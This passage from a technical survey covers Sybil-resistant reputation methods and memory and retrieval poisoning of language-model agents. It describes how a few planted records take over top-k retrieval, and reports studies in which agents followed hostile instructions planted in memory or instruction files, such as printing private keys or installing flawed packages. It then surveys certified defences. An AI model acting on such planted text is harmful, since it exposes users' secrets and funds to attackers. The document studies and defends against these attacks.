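DSybil handles the early-voting problem by giving out trust only when a user needs help. It suits sites where each item is simply good or bad for a given user, whom Yu and colleagues call Alice. It stores a trust value for each voter, starting at zero, and uses only votes in favour of an item. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, which we can set to 1, the item is "overwhelming". DSybil recommends any overwhelming item, or a random one if there are none. Alice then tries it and reports back:

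- If the item was good and not overwhelming, voters with no trust share a total of 0.5 equally, and then every voter's trust doubles.
- If the item was good and overwhelming, nothing changes, because Alice already had enough help.
- If the item was bad, its voters lose half their trust.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by voting for an item that trusted voters already support. A probation period would not work as well, because a false identity could vote correctly ten times and then start cheating. However, the second rule lets attackers keep honest voters from gaining trust by casting so many votes for a good item that its support becomes overwhelming.

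The bound depends on "guides", honest voters who share Alice's taste. Let $D$ be the smallest number of guides whose votes cover a given fraction of the good items, and let $M$ be the largest number of false identities that vote on any one item. Alice can expect at most on the order of $D \log M$ bad recommendations. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in their setting by more than a constant factor.

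For example, suppose that half the items are good, five guides cover 60% of the good ones, and ten billion false identities vote on each item. A guide's trust starts tiny because so many voters share the 0.5, but it can double at most 36 times before reaching its maximum. The five guides can therefore benefit from at most 180 good random picks. Since the guides cover 60% of good items, Alice makes about 300 good random picks in all, and about as many bad ones. Each good pick gives the attackers at most 1.5 units of trust, and each bad overwhelming item takes at least 0.5 from them, so they can make Alice accept at most three bad overwhelming items per good pick, or 900 in all. The expected total is at most 1,200 bad recommendations. With a million false identities per item, the bound would be 733.

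Resnick and Sami's impossibility result applies to DSybil too, because DSybil's bound also grows without limit as $M$ does. But it tolerates any number of identities over time, as long as they don't all vote on the same item. To limit $M$, Yu and colleagues suggest that each identity solve a one-minute computational puzzle every week once an item attracts, say, a billion votes. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one item.

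The DSybil paper calculates the worst case from a year of votes on Digg, a news site, covering 36,103 stories and nearly 500,000 voters. It assumes that half the stories were bad and that only 1% of voters were guides, meaning honest voters who shared the user's taste. With up to ten billion false votes per story, at most about 12% of the recommendations would be bad. This falls to 6% if the user had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had used it for a month. With no attack, 1.3% were bad. The figures are this low because some honest people vote far more than others, so fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories.

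The total stays bounded only while the same guides remain active. When guides leave, their replacements must earn trust from the start, which gives attackers new opportunities. Yu and colleagues expect $D$ to grow at most in proportion to time, so the share of bad recommendations should not rise, but the number of them can keep growing.

### Christiano's protocol: a bound for every honest group

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both need the same source to help the same user many times. On a large marketplace, a buyer may never meet the same reviewer twice. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, addresses this case by pooling all users' experience. In each round, a user has the chance to deal with a resource, such as a merchant, and the protocol decides whether to accept. If it accepts, the user reports a payoff, which can be negative.

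The protocol stores a probability of interaction for every pair, starting at 1. After each report, a learning algorithm slightly raises some probabilities and lowers others. If some group of users would do much better by dealing only with one another and with a certain set of merchants, then a fixed adjustment in that direction would have improved the results. The learning algorithm performs nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment, so a large gap cannot persist. This argument applies to every group at once, so the protocol does not need to identify the honest group.

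If $N$ counts all users and resources, $T$ is the number of rounds and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the honest group's total payoff falls short of this ideal by at most on the order of

$$\sqrt[3]{N T^2}$$

With $k = T/N$ rounds per participant, each additional dishonest user adds a loss of at most order $k^{2/3}$ to the honest group. This bound grows more slowly than the number of interactions. When $k$ grows a thousandfold, the bound grows a hundredfold, so the bound on the loss per interaction falls to a tenth. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss per dishonest user below order $k^{1/2}$, because honest users need that much experience to identify the dishonest ones statistically.

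Unlike the Influence Limiter's bound, this one is measured against what honest users could have achieved among themselves. It limits lost payoff but not how far the stored probabilities may move. Christiano's 2016 version works even when most users are malicious, and it allows a resource's quality to change over time. Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, adds that the extra loss depends on the number of malicious users and not on how much data they send. The bound also becomes much tighter if the system has access to a social network in which honest users have few links to malicious ones.

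The protocol assumes that identities are verifiable, that honest users follow the rules and report their payoffs truthfully, and that each report arrives before the next decision. In the version where users deal with one another, an honest user could gain in the short term by understating a payoff. Christiano estimates that a plausible application might need tens of thousands of interactions per user before the guarantee became useful, though tighter bounds could reduce this to hundreds.

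### What a false identity costs

Under all three methods, an attacker still gains something from each new identity. With the Influence Limiter, the gain is $c/n$ of damage. If an identity costs one dollar and $c/n$ is 0.1, an attacker pays ten dollars for each unit of damage. Halving the starting credit doubles that price, and an honest newcomer needs only about two more correct ratings to reach full influence.

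Christiano admits that the 2014 bounds are too loose to discourage Sybil attacks, and suggests that new users put down a deposit large enough to cover any harm they might do, which they get back if the interaction goes well. The 2017 thesis still lists entry fees as an open problem. Yu and colleagues object that fees drive away the voters a recommendation site depends on.

Software agents already trade in markets where creating an identity costs almost nothing. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies x402, a payment system through which agents buy online services, typically for about a cent. It cites an estimate that an attacker can manipulate a typical reputation in active agent marketplaces for $0.0027. *Anduin* instead bases ratings on past payments. A provider that is new to a buyer gets a rating only through other customers of the providers this buyer already uses. To raise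 a rating, an attacker must pay those honest providers real money through false customers. The rating can never exceed the amount the attacker has spent there, however many false identities the attacker uses.

Ramji and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers in their test had spent, to reach the top of the list for all of them. If the system simply counted shared customers, the same attack would cost $358. Large buyers are cheaper to target relative to their spending. Reaching the top for the biggest one would cost $291, about 2% of what it spent.

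The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses, because otherwise the attacker's money would return to it. A payment shows that somebody bought a service, but not that the service worked. An attacker that keeps paying can keep its rank while selling bad services to every new buyer, so this method makes influence cost money but does not limit the total damage.

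### What an agent's memory would need

Resnick and Sami, Yu and colleagues, and Christiano designed their methods for ratings and votes. The idea that these methods could also work for a language-model agent's memory is an inference, and applying them there would require at least two things that many agents lack.

The first is a persistent identity for each source. The agent would have to record who supplied every note and keep that record when it summarises or merges notes. Sources would also have to return often enough to earn credit. A web page the agent reads once would never have more than its starting allowance. If domain names served as identities, an attacker could buy more of them.

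The second is an outcome that the agent can check and the attacker cannot fake, such as a delivery time. If a review claims that a supplier delivers in eight days, the agent can place an order, record when the parcel arrives and adjust the reviewer's credit. It should use the buyer's own record of the arrival, because the supplier could falsify its tracking page. If a note says that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address, the agent would see the outcome only after sending an invoice, which is too late. It could instead ask the user or look for corroboration from independent sources before acting.

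The agent would also have to measure what each note changed, perhaps by producing its answer with and without the note. This is easiest when the answer is a number. A rating from a new source can move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.55, but an agent either forwards an invoice or does not. For yes-or-no decisions like this, it would need a rule for how much credit a source must have before its notes can affect the decision. A patient attacker could earn that credit with accurate delivery reports and then use it to get one false payment instruction accepted, so the agent would have to track credit separately for harmless and high-stakes decisions.

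## Retrieved memories in language-model agents: how few records decide an answer

The Influence Limiter gives a source influence only after its ratings have helped somebody. Most language-model agents don't apply such a rule to their memories. They retrieve the stored texts that most resemble the current request and add them to the model's prompt, regardless of who wrote them. An attacker therefore needs records that resemble the request more closely than the honest records do, and the number of honest records matters much less.

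### How an agent looks up a memory

A typical memory is a list of short texts, which the system stores together with their embeddings. When a request $q$ arrives, the system computes an embedding $e(q)$ for it too, and scores every record $r$ by cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(q,r) = \frac{e(q)\cdot e(r)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(r)\rVert}$$

It then copies the $k$ highest-scoring records into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. In most of the experiments described here, $k$ is between 3 and 10.

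Some systems count shared words instead of comparing embeddings, or combine the two methods. Others use a second model to choose the relevant records, or load the entire memory at the start of every session. Coding agents also load instruction files from the project folder. The similarity score does not depend on who wrote a record, whether it is true or how many other records contradict it.

### Two records among ten thousand

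Suppose a purchasing agent has 10,000 honest notes about one supplier, all recording delivery times of about ten days, and a competitor adds two notes that give 30 days. To estimate the delivery time, the agent retrieves the three notes that best match its question. If both hostile notes are among them, the agent reads two notes that give 30 days and one that gives about ten. Even if the agent took the median of the three, its answer would be 30 days, although the median of all 10,002 notes would still be about ten.

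In general, let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ be the similarity scores of the honest records. To fill $m$ of the $k$ places, an attacker needs $m$ records that all score above $s_{k-m+1}$. A majority requires $m = \lfloor k/2\rfloor + 1$. If the store holds $N$ honest records, the smallest attacker share that can decide the answer is then

$$\frac{m}{N+m}$$

This is a breakdown point adapted to an agent with a decision threshold, and it shrinks towards zero as the store grows.

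| Honest records | Planted records for a majority when $k=3$ | Share of the store | Planted records needed against a median of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.0002% | 1,000,000 |

Retrieving ten records instead of three raises the number needed from two to six, but it still doesn't depend on $N$.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested this on a store of 100,000 documents with $k = 10$. Each additional document the attacker planted took about one more of the ten places, until ten planted documents held nearly all of them. The tenth-best honest document typically scored only about 0.68, so planted documents had ample room to score higher. A small language model that read the retrieved documents repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted questions, and for none of them when the planted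 documents were absent.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar effect from just five documents aimed at a particular query, or 0.10–0.14% of the collection. On one dataset, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.465 to 0.183. Such a small share was enough because the documents were targeted, so the result does not measure the effect of randomly corrupting the same share of the collection.

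Agent memories show the same pattern at a smaller scale. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) had a data-analysis agent read a document that led it to build a memory of 110 task records, ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation. For each of 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved the top three records by shared words and the top three by embedding similarity. The planted records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). A planted record had to rank highly on only one of the two measures to be retrieved. By comparison, an attacker who controlled 9% of the values in a dataset could move the median by about 0.13 standard deviations. Srivastava and He did not measure how often the agent took the unsafe shortcuts after retrieving them.

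### When honest records compete

The formula assumes that the attacker's records can outscore the honest ones, which is harder when the memory already holds honest records very close to the question.

In 2025, Dong and colleagues published MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user's queries lead an agent to write false records into a memory shared with other users. They reported that over 95% of injections succeeded, and that the attack then changed the agent's answers over 70% of the time on most datasets. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). The false records told the agent to use one patient's data in place of another's. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the minimum number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, and retrieved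 the top three.

With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. When the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 6%. The honest records were closer to the later question because they mentioned only that patient, while the hostile ones also mentioned the other patient. Doubling the number of hostile queries from two to four made no significant difference. Records ranked below the top three have no effect, however many there are.

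Retrieving more records raised the attacker's success rate, to 20% with five records and 38% with ten. The memory then held only ten records, six honest and four hostile, so retrieving ten returned all of them. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that with five planted documents, attack success rose and then fell as the number of retrieved documents ($k$) grew, because more honest documents diluted the hostile ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about dilution. These findings are compatible because a larger $k$ helps an attacker whose records rank just below the honest ones but hurts one whose records already rank at the top. A designer who doesn't know which attacker to expect therefore can't count on either effect.

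Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That follows only if enough of those records are close to the question under attack. Pathak and Sharma's 100,000 documents gave almost no protection because few of them were close to the question. The re-test also used only one pair of patients.

### A trust score from the agent's own model

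Sunil and colleagues then added a defence that gives every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combines a model's judgment of the record with checks for unsafe code and known attack phrases. The agent stores only records with high scores, lowers the scores as records age, and ignores records whose scores fall too far. In each run, the same model did the agent's work and judged the results.

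With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records. This kept out every false record but left the agent with no memory to learn from. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, each of the 82 with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those stored were poisoned. A second check at retrieval, with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of them. Reducing trust in records as they age doesn't help much either, because legitimate and poisoned records lose it at the same rate.

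Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score tracked the model's confidence, so a well-phrased falsehood passed. Unlike the credit balance in the Influence Limiter, the score did not depend on whether a source's earlier records had proved useful.

### From a planted record to a later action

Most experiments study a single record that changes the agent's behavior as soon as the agent reads it, rather than a gradual accumulation of records that are each too weak to change it alone.

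Dash and colleagues, who described the four channels through which outside text reaches memory, trace the problem to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which are vague about what to save and tell the model to condense a history without regard to its sources. The other five are in the system around the model. For example, nothing checks a record before the agent stores it, and an agent that refines its own procedures can build later versions around a harmful step.

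Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted on" counts only cases where the agent had written the record.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: written | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
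| Order that takes effect when the user says yes | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives condensing | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

About 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES led to a later action, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, so one hostile record is enough, and it doesn't have to rank highly in a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent chooses to search it. Five of the six classes test a decisive record. The sixth relies on repetition, which is a form of accumulation, but the repetition happens before the write and ends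 in one stored claim. Results may differ with other models, and many cases gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as external data, instead of letting the agent find it with a tool.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied "sleeper memories", false statements about the user that lie dormant until a relevant request comes up. They paired 700 documents with false memories and tested six models. When the models managed their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

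A separate model that selected relevant memories picked the false one for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. When an agent had the false memory in its context during a related task, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases. The full attack, from the document to the later action, succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. This test also involved a single decisive record, and the attacker only had to guess the subject of a future request.

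Stricter instructions about what to save brought the write rate close to zero for several models, but some of that protection depended on the attacker not knowing the instructions. With the best-performing instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6% of the false preferences and beliefs, but 65% once the attack had adapted to the defence. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders assume the attacker knows the defence, so they should plan for the 65% rate.

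### What happens over many sessions

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how one hostile tool result in a sequence of tasks affects what an agent does in later ones. It has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, which the agent runs with five different memory systems. When all the tasks came from one domain and the attacker had tuned its text to the memory system, the agent pursued the attacker's aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks. The A-MEM memory system returned hostile text in 93% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in about half of those.

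Honest records already in memory weakened the attack, as they had in the hospital test. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations before a mixed sequence of tasks began. For two systems, A-MEM and Memora, the share of tasks with hostile retrievals was more than 30 percentage points lower than in the same kind of sequence without that history. For a third, Letta, it fell from 56% to 8%, and the agent never acted on the hostile records it still retrieved. Across the five systems, the agent pursued the attacker's aim in at most about 5% of later tasks. But an attacker may need only one success, and with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

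Here the attacker planted one text, hoping it would suit many later tasks, so each new honest record could compete with it for retrieval. Pathak and Sharma's attacker aimed several documents at one question, and these faced little competition. The breakdown point in the table above describes the second attacker, and a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume that kind of attacker.

Yang and colleagues also traced how hostile text spreads. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may record what it did, and that new record can contain the instruction too. With the tuned attacks, between 37% and 63% of hostile retrievals, depending on the memory system, included a copy that the agent had added to memory after the attacker's single original text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make an instruction look like established practice.

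### Coding agents and their instruction files

However, in preliminary experiments for *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026), untrusted content rarely made the coding agents Claude Code and Codex overwrite the text files that hold their standing instructions and project notes. The researchers therefore put hostile instructions into the files themselves and tested what followed, since a user might copy such a file from a public forum.

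The high write rates for sleeper memories don't necessarily contradict this. Agents seem to treat instruction files as more privileged than a list of facts about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues also used an automated search to find effective wording, whereas Gadgil and colleagues made only exploratory attempts and report no rates for them.

Instructions already in the files often worked. In ten trials per combination, an instruction to install an outdated software package with known flaws succeeded 80–100% of the time on three of the four models. An instruction to add code that prints the user's private key succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, 30% on GPT-5.2 and none on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An instruction to recommend a particular credit card succeeded in every trial on GPT-5.5 and none on Opus 4.7.

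Opus 4.7 recognised the credit-card rule as an attack, refused to follow it and asked the user whether to delete it. But the rule was still in the file at the end of nine of ten three-session sequences, so a weaker model that later opened the same project would find it.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) found little effect on the code itself when three agent configurations did 36 programming tasks with instruction files written to discourage safety checks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Of 204 pairs of solutions, each with one written with a hostile file and one without, 15 were secure only without the file and 15 only with it. Each agent did each task once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The files also gave general advice,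 while Gadgil and colleagues planted specific orders, which may be easier for an agent to carry out. Both studies test decisive instructions that the agent can read in every session, so neither measures how records compete in a similarity ranking.

### Does planted text accumulate?

Every hostile report shifts a running average, but with similarity retrieval, a hostile record can affect an answer only if it ranks among the $k$ records retrieved for the question, which is why doubling the number of hostile records in the hospital test did not help. Once an attacker's records fill all $k$ places, adding more about that question has no further effect.

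Gadgil and colleagues found mixed effects from repeated exposure. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction to print the private key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because the code from the first session served as a precedent. Planting different attacks together sometimes worked against the attacker. Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when the attempt to expose the key came before it. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that detecting one attack made the model more cautious about the next. Each sequence had only ten trials, so these differences are suggestive at best.

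None of these experiments tested whether a long series of slightly biased records makes an agent's behaviour drift. Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning to future work. The evidence that a few well-matched records can decide an answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence for slow drift in text memories.

### Why a limit on writes does not limit the effect

An obvious precaution is to limit how many records each source may write. If each source may add $w$ records a day and the attacker controls $A$ sources, it can add at most $wAt$ records in $t$ days. It reaches the $m$ records it needs after

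$$t = \frac{m}{wA}$$

With $k = 3$, one source and one record a day, that takes two days. At one record a month, it takes two months. Hostile records stay in memory until someone deletes them, so the limit only delays the attacker, as the cap on the vendor's score did.

Deleting every record after $L$ days permanently caps the number of hostile records at $wAL$. But to protect a majority when $k = 3$, that cap must be below two. At one record a week and a lifetime of 30 days, a single source can have four or five records in memory. A limit strict enough to keep the cap below two would also leave honest sources almost no room.

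Influence depends on the $k$ places in the context, so a limit should apply to those places rather than to the number of stored records. An agent could accept at most one retrieved record from each source. An attacker with one identity would then hold at most one place, however many records it had stored. This requires reliable labels for where records came from, and an attacker with two Sybil identities could still take two places out of three.

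Even one place may be enough for an attacker to change the answer, because the model reads its retrieved records together and may follow an instruction in one of them regardless of what the other two contain. Limiting how many places an attacker can hold limits their influence on the answer only if the agent combines the records so that no single one can dominate, for instance by answering from each record separately and taking a vote. The vote still fails if the attacker holds most of the places.

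## Certificates from voting, time windows and differential privacy

If an agent answers from each record separately and takes a vote, an attacker has to control enough votes to change the result. This makes it possible to prove how much poisoning a particular answer can withstand. Security researchers call such a proof a certificate. It guarantees that no attack within a given budget, such as a number of poisoned records, can change the answer, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

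### One vote for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used voting to protect classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. They divide the training items into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each part, and return the category with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed calculation on an item's own contents, decides which part the item joins, so honest items stay in the same part when an attacker adds or deletes others. If the system assigned items in order of arrival, one inserted item could move every later item to a different part and change all the models.

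With hashing, adding or deleting one item changes at most one model, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on whether a vendor is reliable, with 36 for "yes" and 14 for "no". Each poisoned item can turn one "yes" into a "no", so after 11 items the vote could be 25 to 25. The method numbers the categories in advance and breaks ties in favour of the lower number. The budget is therefore 11 items if "yes" has the lower number and 10 if "no" does. In general, if the winning category $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the budget is

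$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival category $c'$ has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Altering an item counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one item and inserting another, possibly into a different part.

On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figure was nine. More parts give more votes but leave each model with less data, and recognising photographs takes more data than recognising digits. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. Under the conjecture, if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer correctly, no defence with $N$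 examples can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. So is its extension, *Finite Aggregation* (2022), which certifies against more poisoned examples by using each training example in several models.

### A budget for everything ever stored

The budget covers the whole training set, however long the system took to collect it. An attacker who adds one item a day exceeds a budget of 11 on the twelfth day. The answer may stay the same for longer, because a poisoned item doesn't always change its model's vote, but nothing guarantees that. The attacker also knows the hash function, so they can reword each item until it falls into a part they haven't yet poisoned.

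More honest data does not raise the budget while the number of parts stays at 50, and even a unanimous vote withstands at most 25 hostile items. The system could instead add parts as data arrives, keeping each part at $m$ items. If a share $\nu$ of all items is hostile, the attacker can poison at most a fraction $\nu m$ of the parts. A 36–14 vote withstands poisoning of 22% of the parts, so with 1% of items hostile, each part could hold up to 22 items. The guarantee would last as long as the attacker's share did not grow and the vote's percentage margin did not shrink, but every model would have to learn from 22 items.

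Hostile items in the same part can change only one vote, however many there are. A designer could therefore hash each source's identity instead of the item's text, so that everything from one source falls into one part. The budget would then be a number of sources, and a single source could send a million items without changing more than one vote. An attacker with 12 Sybil identities in different parts could still exceed a budget of 11.

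Like the cap on the vendor's score, the certificate blocks honest corrections, so 11 honest reports that the vendor has become unreliable can't change the answer either.

### Answering from isolated passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models that answer from retrieved text. Its system, RobustRAG, gives the model each retrieved passage on its own and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. An attacker who controls one of ten passages can't change the result if the leading choice is at least two votes ahead among the other nine.

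Free-form answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and asks the model to respond using only the frequent ones. At the settings used for short answers, a keyword must appear in two of ten answers, so a word that only the hostile passage supports is never kept. The attacker can still add one count to a word that a single honest answer used, bringing it to the threshold. To certify a question, the researchers therefore run the model on every possible combination of these borderline words and check that it always answers correctly. If five or fewer passages contain anything relevant, one mention is enough, and a single hostile passage can supply the answer.

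For each possible next word, another version adds up the probabilities the model gives that word after reading each passage. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a hostile passage can change any word's total by at most 1, much as clipping limits a hostile update.

The 2024 tests used ten passages, one of them hostile, and small models that are now old. The table gives the ranges for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

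| Task | Correct with no attack | Certified correct under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

In tests against two attacks, the attacker got its chosen answer at most 15% of the time with the defence and 37–100% of the time without it. The certified share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. A better model would not change that, because benign passages must outnumber malicious ones.

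This budget counts places in the model's context, not records in the store. An attacker who adds one well-matched record a day would hold half of the ten places in five days. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they protect only the step after retrieval. They consider a small number of hostile passages realistic for web search, where getting many malicious pages into the top results is hard. An agent's memory that ranks records only by similarity lacks this obstacle. Isolation also prevents the model from combining two notes, such as one with the user's flight number and another with that airline's baggage rules.

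### Later certificates for retrieval and memory

Several newer methods are designed to make better use of the retrieved documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses signals such as search rank and searches for a large set of documents that do not contradict one another. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) moves the partitioning into the retrieval step, and *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses geometric consensus to choose a trusted context.

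*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses geometry, and bounds a displacement. The method forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and represents each subset as a point. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them, and answers from the passages in the subset at the centre. Subsets with no hostile passage must be in the majority. Ten passages form 45 pairs, of which 28 contain no hostile passage if two passages are hostile, but only 21 if three are, so the budget is two hostile passages. The budget falls as the subsets get larger.

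Let $R$ be a radius large enough for a ball around the original centre to hold a majority of the points after any attack within the budget. The new ball also holds a majority, so the two balls share at least one point, and their centres are at most $2R$ apart. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But limiting how far the centre can move does not always protect a decision, because two notes that give delivery times of 10 and 30 days may lie very close together.

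Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, deals with memories that an agent keeps writing while people use it. A server signs each record that arrives through the normal channel, and the agent ignores unsigned records. This stops somebody who has broken into the database, but a legitimate user can still plant a record by talking to the agent. The agent therefore retrieves 20 signed candidates, draws five at random, answers from those five, and repeats the draw four more times. If one candidate is hostile, each draw includes it with probability 0.25. The probability that at least three of the five draws include it, and so that it could control a majority, is

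$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

In 450 trials with one hostile record, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 93–100% to 8.0%. The rate rises to 40.2% with two hostile records and 68.4% with three. A consensus check that offers no certificate did at least as well against one hostile record, with a success rate of 3.8% for the attack.

The 10.4% limit applies to one answer. If users ask the question ten times and the agent makes a new random draw each time, the limit on the chance of at least one bad answer is about 66%. The method also relies on a judge model that labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. An agent with a judge that could do this reliably could discard the malicious answers without a vote. Voting by identical wording works badly because honest answers vary in wording while hostile ones repeat the same false claim. On the same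 sets of answers from 15 scenarios, the attack won 93% of votes by wording and 13% of votes by the judge's labels.

### Measuring an attack in months

Where an attacker can post any number of items, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit how long the attack has been going on. Every item has a date on which it became available, and they assume that the attacker can't falsify this date. If the poisoned items date from $t_{\text{first}}$ to $t_{\text{last}}$ and data collection ends at $t_{\text{end}}$, then

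$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1$$

If a system trains on data up to the end of December, an attack that ran from March to May has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three months. The attacker may add or delete any number of items during those three months.

The defence trains one new model each month on the latest $n$ months of data, and the latest $k$ models vote. An attack that began $\tau$ months ago can affect only the $\tau$ newest models. Suppose $n = 1$, $k = 24$ and the vote is 20 to 4. An attack that began up to eight months ago can flip at most eight votes, which would produce a tie. The certificate covers an earliness of at least eight months if the tie rule favours the original winner, and seven if it doesn't.

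A longer training window also lets an attack of limited duration affect more models. Each item stays in the training data for $n$ months, so an attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect $\tau + n - 1$ models. With $n = 12$, a single month of poisoning reaches 12 of the 24 voting models.

Wang and Feizi tested this by predicting the categories of 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. Without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. With $n = 1$ and $k = 24$, the vote lost little of that accuracy. For a sizable share of the headlines, it provably withstood attacks that had begun up to 8–11 months earlier, or that had lasted up to 6–9 months. The figures for duration are lower because that certificate has to cover a brief attack at any point in the past two years.

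### When the attacker never leaves

If an attacker is always present, duration and earliness both grow by a month every month. After two years, even one poisoned item a month has reached all 24 models, and neither certificate applies. If the attack stops, its effect disappears completely once every model that learned from a poisoned item has left the vote, which with $n = 1$ happens 24 months after the last poisoned item.

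An attacker who is always active can be tolerated only if something else limits the attack. In the 20–4 example with one month of data per model, the result is safe if the attacker is active in at most seven of any 24 months, or eight if a tie keeps the original result.

Bose and colleagues instead assume that the attacker supplies a fixed share of the data forever. Their method for such patient attackers applies to the anomaly detector, and they extend it to linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of an input's features to choose between two categories. At each step, the classifier shrinks its stored weights by a fraction $\eta\sigma$ and adds at most $\eta$ in the direction of the new example. The length of the weight vector therefore can't exceed $\eta/(\eta\sigma) = 1/\sigma$, which has the same form as the vendor's ceiling $c/\lambda$.

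For attacker shares of 1–5%, they calculated limits on the classifier's long-run average error on image tasks, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above those limits. They also applied the method to a model that learns from human ratings to score how helpful a language model's answers are. The certificate limits the average error over time but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer stays the same.

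### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was originally a way to keep a model from revealing any one person's data. A private learner adds random noise, so that changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and usually more noise. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, point out that this also limits poisoning. An attacker who changes $k$ records can be treated as making $k$ single changes in a row, and the factors multiply:

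$$\Pr[\text{outcome after } k \text{ changes}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome on honest data}]$$

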